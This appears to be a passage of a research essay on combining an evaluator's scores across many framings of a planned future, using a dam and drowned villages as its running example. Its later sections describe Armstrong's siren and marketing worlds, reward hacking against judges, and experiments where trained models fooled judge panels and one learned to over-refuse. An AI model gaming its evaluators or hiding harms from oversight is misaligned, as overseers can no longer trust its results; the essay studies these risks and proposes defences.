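Li and colleagues (2025), who also propose a different remedy for contaminated data, criticise DORO more severely. They show that its trimming can discard good data and keep the outliers. Their example is finding the centre of a cloud of points in 100 dimensions, where nearly all the good points lie about 10 units from the true centre, in every direction. A tenth of the data are outliers that all sit at one spot, also 10 units from the centre.

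The average of all the data is then about 1 unit from the true centre, towards the outliers. The outliers are 9 units from that average, while a typical good point is slightly more than 10 units from it. The algorithm drops the farthest points, which are good points on the opposite side. The next estimate therefore moves closer to the outliers, making them look even more normal. Li and colleagues conclude that DORO's algorithm is a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the intended solution.

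This spiral can't happen with a fixed list of scores, because nothing is re-estimated. But the example shows how a shared error can make accurate data look extreme. If nine framings leave out the drowned villages and score high, the low score from the one framing that mentions them is the outlier.

### When the rare description is the accurate one

The preponderance criterion follows a person's usual choice and disregards the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that a rare condition may be the one under which people choose best. For example, someone might misunderstand the facts about their options unless those facts are presented in one particular form.

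Suppose nine descriptions of the flooded valley give the new lake's height in metres above sea level, and a tenth says that the water would cover the roof of the primary school. An evaluator who knows the valley could work this out from the height, but might not. If they approve the future under the first nine descriptions only because they missed this, and reject it under the tenth, then nine approvals based on a misunderstanding would outnumber the one informed rejection.

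It isn't always clear which framing leads to the better judgment. One might describe the loss of the villages in general terms, and another might describe a family leaving its home on the last day. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar dispute over people who plan one thing and then choose another when the moment comes. One could trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, or the later one because people fully appreciate a need only when they feel it. They conclude that patterns of choice can't determine which to trust. By the same reasoning, the vivid framing may have made the evaluator overreact, or it may have made them grasp for the first time what the loss would mean.

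Bernheim and Rangel object to asking the evaluator which of their answers should count, because the reply is just another choice made under its own conditions. If someone replies calmly a week later, their reply can't show whether calm or immediate judgements deserve more trust. Asking how much weight to give that reply leads to an endless series of further questions, and the answers may conflict.

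They also consider keeping the choices that fit together and ignoring isolated anomalies. But any choice is coherent on its own. The nine scores of 80 agree with each other, but the single 5 is coherent too, so someone still has to decide which is the anomaly.

### Excluding a framing only if the evaluator misunderstood it

Bernheim and Rangel would instead exclude a choice only on evidence that the person misperceived the options. In their example, the options are described partly in writing to someone in a dark room. The darkness is evidence of misperception, and an eye doctor's finding that the person is blind would be equally good evidence, as would a brain scan showing damage to the circuits that process vision.

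Besides testing what the person knew, Bernheim and Rangel would treat a choice as suspect if the person calls it a mistake because they had misunderstood something. Regret alone wouldn't count as evidence. The person may have attended to only some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted what a choice would lead to. On this view, the mistake lies in what the person believed about their options, not in what they chose given that belief.

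This kind of evidence can distinguish A from D. Suppose that in A, the evaluator read "one in ten households loses its home" as a statement about the whole city instead of the valley. Asking the evaluator how many households would have to move reveals the error. Without that framing, A has nine scores of 80 and passes even under unanimity. In D, the evaluator answers correctly, so the score of 5 stays. If the same questions show that the evaluator misunderstood the other nine framings, those scores are dropped instead, and D fails under every rule.

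A check like this needn't be perfect. Suppose it excludes 70 percent of mistaken objections and 5 percent of correct ones. Take 1,000 futures with these scores, of which 100 are unacceptable, and let K be 10. Approving them all gives a loss of 1,000, and rejecting them all gives a loss of 900. If we approve only those whose lone objection the check excludes, we wrongly reject 270 and wrongly approve 5, for a total loss of 320. But once K is above 126, the five wrong approvals add so much loss that rejecting all 1,000 is better.

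When there is no direct evidence, Bernheim and Rangel would let people label a situation "provisionally suspect" if it seems likely to cause misunderstanding. Anyone who disagrees can then check whether the conclusion changes when that situation is counted. The 80 percent share rule approves A with or without the label. Under unanimity, the verdict depends on the label, so the dispute is worth resolving.

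If nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who understood what they were choosing. This departs from their principle of respecting the person's own choices, and they reserve it for extreme cases such as dementia. A second evaluator could likewise replace one who misread most of the framings.

The method has two important limits. An evaluator may understand every framing perfectly and still approve the future under nine and reject it under one, which leaves nothing to exclude. The method also can't exclude the judgment of an evaluator who never heard about the villages, because that evaluator hasn't misunderstood anything.

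### Sending split verdicts back

Another way to use more than the scores is to add a third verdict, "investigate". If nine framings pass and one fails, someone finds out what the tenth revealed, how serious it is, and whether the plan could avoid it. The evaluator then judges the future again, seeing both the objection and the case for the plan. Unlike a comprehension check, this can resolve cases where the evaluator understood every framing but some omitted an important fact.

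Suppose an investigation always finds the right verdict and carries a loss of c, where a false rejection is a loss of 1. It is worthwhile if c is less than both rK and 1 − r, the expected losses from approving and rejecting without investigating. If K is 10 and r is 10 percent, c must be below 0.9. If r is only 0.1 percent, c must be below 0.01; otherwise it is better to approve despite the objection. For any given K, investigations are most valuable when r is close to the point where rejecting without investigating becomes better than approving.

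The main drawback is the number of cases, since with ten framings and the failure rate from the earlier example, 40 percent of acceptable futures get at least one no. A comprehension check can reduce this number. In the example with 1,000 futures, it removes 635 objections and leaves 365 to investigate, but it also causes five false approvals. These cost 50 at K = 10, so checking first saves money if each investigation costs more than about 0.08 and the check costs little.

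People could abuse either method. A supporter of the plan might demand comprehension tests only for framings that got a no, or keep demanding new tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly excluding a correct objection, and the errors are independent, ten tests have about a 40 percent chance of excluding it. The best protection is probably to write the questions before anyone sees the scores, ask them about every framing, and ask them only once.

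An opponent can use investigations to delay a plan. By raising a new objection whenever the last inquiry ends, they can block the plan without ever being right, particularly if it has a deadline. It would help to allow only one investigation of each alleged flaw, however many framings mention it, and to set a date by which the evaluator must decide. But someone has to choose the default verdict for inquiries that run out of time, and that choice again depends on a guess about r.

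Whoever writes up the findings also has considerable power, because the evaluator will read the report as one more description of the future. A supporter who picks the investigator could get a report that mentions the villages accurately, but only in its last paragraph. Letting the person who raised the objection reply to the report would make this harder, but would lengthen the inquiry.

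## When the future itself was chosen to pass

The error rates so far apply to futures that nobody selected for their scores. A planning system could search thousands of plans and return one whose future passes the rule. The evaluator then sees this future only because it passes, so passing is weaker evidence that it is acceptable.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines a secretly hostile AI under tight control. It can only design future worlds, show them to people, and carry out the one they approve. It must do this honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to show. It would design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering. The values, questions and checks people use to inspect a world are far simpler than the world itself, which leaves a lot of room to hide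 things.

The argument also applies without a hostile AI. If such an AI could design this world, then the world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it, and a search through all possible futures for the one that looks best might find it.

Siren worlds are probably rare, because they need machinery to conceal the suffering. But the same search has a more general problem, which Armstrong calls *marketing worlds*. These rank near the top because everything in them helps them look good to an observer. Nobody hid anything in them on purpose, but they may be terrible in other respects. Really good worlds tend to rank lower, since their inhabitants don't spend their time showing an observer how happy they are. Adding stages of inspection doesn't solve this, because the search will then favour worlds that do well at every stage.

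Armstrong's remedy is to search less. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10¹⁰² worlds will contain about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren or marketing worlds, so choosing the best-looking world in the sample is fairly safe. One could also take the first acceptable world, or consider only the outcomes of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. (This last option fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that itself tries to pass the inspection.)

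### Does the best-looking future have to be bad?

Some commenters on the essay doubted that the worlds that look best would differ from the worlds that are best. One thought the best-looking world might be good. Armstrong answered with an example of two superintelligences, one looking after happy, independent people and the other controlling puppets that can appear to feel anything. If an observer ranks both worlds on a scale that the superintelligences know, the superintelligence with the puppets has more ways to score highly.

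Another commenter accepted that the world with the highest score is probably not the best one, but pointed out that it needn't be worse than average. If the score is our best estimate of what we value, a random world with a lower score should be worse on average. Armstrong replied that resources are limited. If we measure bananas but also want apples, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. The commenter's objection seems right wherever the measured and unmeasured goods don't compete for resources.

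A third commenter thought that good features usually occur together. Someone who asks for a fast, efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without asking for it, and a society with few abortions will probably also have less poverty and better education. Armstrong answered that some worlds have a lot of both goods, but the world with the *most* of one may have none of the other. The world with the fewest abortions may have no conceptions, or no people. The car example shows that a search can't sacrifice a feature that the measured features depend on. This doesn't protect people who take a lot of resources to help and don't affect anything the evaluator measures.

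The commenter whose earlier proposal inspired the essay asked why the search would be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation requires something close to a full account of human values. Years later, someone asked him whether careful modelling of uncertainty, as in his defence of averaging, would be enough. He largely agreed that it would, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

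### What a search can sacrifice under each rule

A system that looks for the cheapest plan that passes will save money wherever the rule allows. The table shows the effect with ten equally weighted framings and a bar of 50. Some framings score 0, and each cell gives the score that all the others need for the future to pass.

| Rule | One framing scores 0 | Two framings score 0 | Three framings score 0 |
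|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.02 | 60.6 | 78.1 | Cannot pass |
| 80% share | 50 | 50 | Cannot pass |
| Worst 30% | 75 | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.05 | Cannot pass | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |
| Unanimity | Cannot pass | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

Under the 80 percent share, a plan that is disastrous under two of the ten framings still passes with only 50 under each of the other eight. If two of the ten framings mention the drowned villages, the cheapest passing plan spends nothing on resettling the villagers, because resettlement costs money and doesn't change the verdict. A plan that nobody had optimised might have treated them decently by chance. Futures that pass under exactly 80 percent of framings and are terrible under the rest might be rare among plans in general, but a search for the cheapest passing plan tends to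 find them.

Under the mean, a low score reduces the result, but high scores elsewhere can make up for it. The search will therefore seek out framings where high scores are easy to get. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note the same weakness in averaging reward models: an AI can exploit a single model that overrates its answers. Taking the lowest reward prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate those answers.

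The worst-fraction average and the soft minimum penalize low scores more heavily, but a future can still pass with some framings at 0. By the earlier calculation, if all other framings score 100, up to 15 percent can score 0 under the worst-30-percent rule. Under the soft minimum, about 27 percent can at β = 0.02 and about 7.6 percent at β = 0.05. Scores also can't go below 0, so once a framing scores 0, the search can make that aspect of the future much worse without lowering the result. A scale with no lower limit would fix this for every rule that uses the size of the scores, but it would also let one planted framing make any future fail.

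Unanimity requires a future to pass under every framing, so the search selects futures that have nothing objectionable about them in the terms the framings use. Some of these will be good. Others may be bland, because a plan that changes very little gives people little to object to. Others may do harm that no framing mentions. For example, if the framings cover the city, the villages, the farmers downstream, the wildlife and the budget, the search might abandon the dam and instead drain the groundwater under a neighbouring country. This plan could pass under all ten framings.

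### How many candidates it takes

Even a search that doesn't aim at the evaluator's weaknesses will find some of them by luck. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, the chance of finding a rare error depends on how common it is and how many candidates one draws. In the earlier example with 20 independent framings, an unacceptable future passes by luck 5.1 percent of the time if 16 approvals are enough and 0.004 percent of the time under unanimity. If each of N independent unacceptable candidates passes with probability x, the chance that at least one passes is

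1 − (1 − x)ᴺ.

| Unacceptable candidates | At least one passes 16 of 20 | At least one passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | Practically certain | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | Practically certain |

(The 31 percent comes from the unrounded probability, 0.0037 percent.)

These chances matter most if the system is searching for a bad future that will be approved, or if the bad futures that pass also rank highest on whatever it is maximising. If the system returns the first candidate to pass, the chance that this candidate is acceptable depends on how rare acceptable candidates are. If only one in 1,000 is acceptable, the first to pass under 16 of 20 framings is acceptable 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the first to pass under all 20.

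Unanimity still rejects 64 percent of acceptable candidates, but this does less harm in a search, because the system can move on to the next one. The main argument against strict rules is therefore weaker when there are many candidates and it is easy to try another.

Sah's formula already accounts for this, because λ includes the odds that a future is unacceptable. If those odds are 999 to 1 and both kinds of error are equally bad, λ is almost the 1,000 used earlier, so the best rule again requires 20 approvals out of 20, or 85 out of 100. With enough framings, making acceptable futures ten times rarer raises the requirement by only about one approval.

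Adding framings can thus protect against luck better than raising the required share. If the rule requires 85 approvals out of 100, the chance that any of 10,000 unacceptable futures passes is about 0.05 percent. But this assumes the framings are independent. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, 3.3 percent of unacceptable futures pass under all 20 framings, and the chance that at least one of 100 such futures passes is about 96 percent.

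A similar adjustment is possible for averages. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a search that picks the candidate with the highest average score out of K. If the errors in the average follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance v, it overstates the quality of the chosen candidate by at most

√(2v ln K)

in expectation. If the standard deviation is 5 points, this is about 15 points for 100 candidates and 21 for 10,000. One could raise the bar by this amount, which grows slowly with the size of the search. A constant overestimate needs a separate correction. Wahi notes that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which candidate ranks highest, but it can lift an unacceptable future over a fixed bar.

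### Experiments with several judges

A system that learns from the evaluator's verdicts can pass much more often than it would by luck. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a language model without access to the right answers learned to answer school maths problems in ways that it would itself judge correct. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that it accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

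Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share accepted unanimously by a panel of three families rose from 44 percent to an average of 65 percent over three training runs (55 percent in the run with the smallest increase). Training the model directly against the unanimous verdict didn't solve the problem. The calculation above used a fixed chance that an unacceptable future passes, so it underestimates the risk of this kind of search.

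The same thing can happen when a system revises its instructions instead of its internal weights. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Afrin and Shihab compared several rules directly on 120 maths problems, choosing among 32 answers to each problem using scores from five judges. Ranking answers by their lowest score led to a correct choice 10.8 percent of the time, and ranking them by their mean score did so 10.0 percent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Only about 37 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the rules. Using all five judges was slightly better than using one.

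Optimising against judges can also eliminate good options. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer trivia questions or admit that they didn't know. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training with this judge, one model refused to name 98 percent of the former capitals it had known, in questions that were not in its training data. When a majority vote of five judges was used, the two models refused to name 85 and 95 percent, because the judges shared the doubt.

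This limits the argument that false rejections do little harm in a search. The argument holds if they fall at random, because another acceptable candidate will come along. But if every framing makes dams look bad, a system that learns from the verdicts may stop proposing dams, and the evaluator won't see the acceptable ones.

All these experiments used tasks other than judging futures, and those with several judges varied the judge, not the description. They are therefore only indirect evidence about framings.

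### When every framing leaves out the same fact

If two futures differ only in facts that none of the framings mention, the evaluator reads the same descriptions of both, so they get the same verdict under every rule, like A and D. A search makes such omissions more dangerous, because spending on the missing feature never helps a plan pass. In the groundwater example, money spent on protecting the neighbouring country would do nothing to get the plan approved.

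Afrin and Shihab prove a related result about errors that all judges share. A score is the sum of a future's true quality and the judge's error. If the quality were 30 points lower and every judge's error 30 points higher, the scores would not change. Agreement between judges therefore can't rule out a shared error, and finding one requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

A second list of framings that the system never sees can provide outside evidence. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested giving an AI only half of the requirements and measuring how often it happened to meet the rest. In the same way, the system could search using 20 framings, and the evaluator could then read 20 others. If the plan passes under all of the first list but only 12 of the second, the search has probably exploited the first list. The second list loses its value if the system can keep proposing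 plans until one passes both. It also can't reveal a fact that both lists omit, so different people should ideally write the second list.

Zhou found that a more effective remedy for maths problems was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers, but committing first reduced this to 1.2 percent. An evaluator could likewise start from the plan itself, before reading any framings, and write down where the water would come from and who else depends on it. This might expose the groundwater plan. But the method would probably be less reliable for futures, because a maths problem has one answer that a good judge can find, while nobody can work out all the consequences of a plan.
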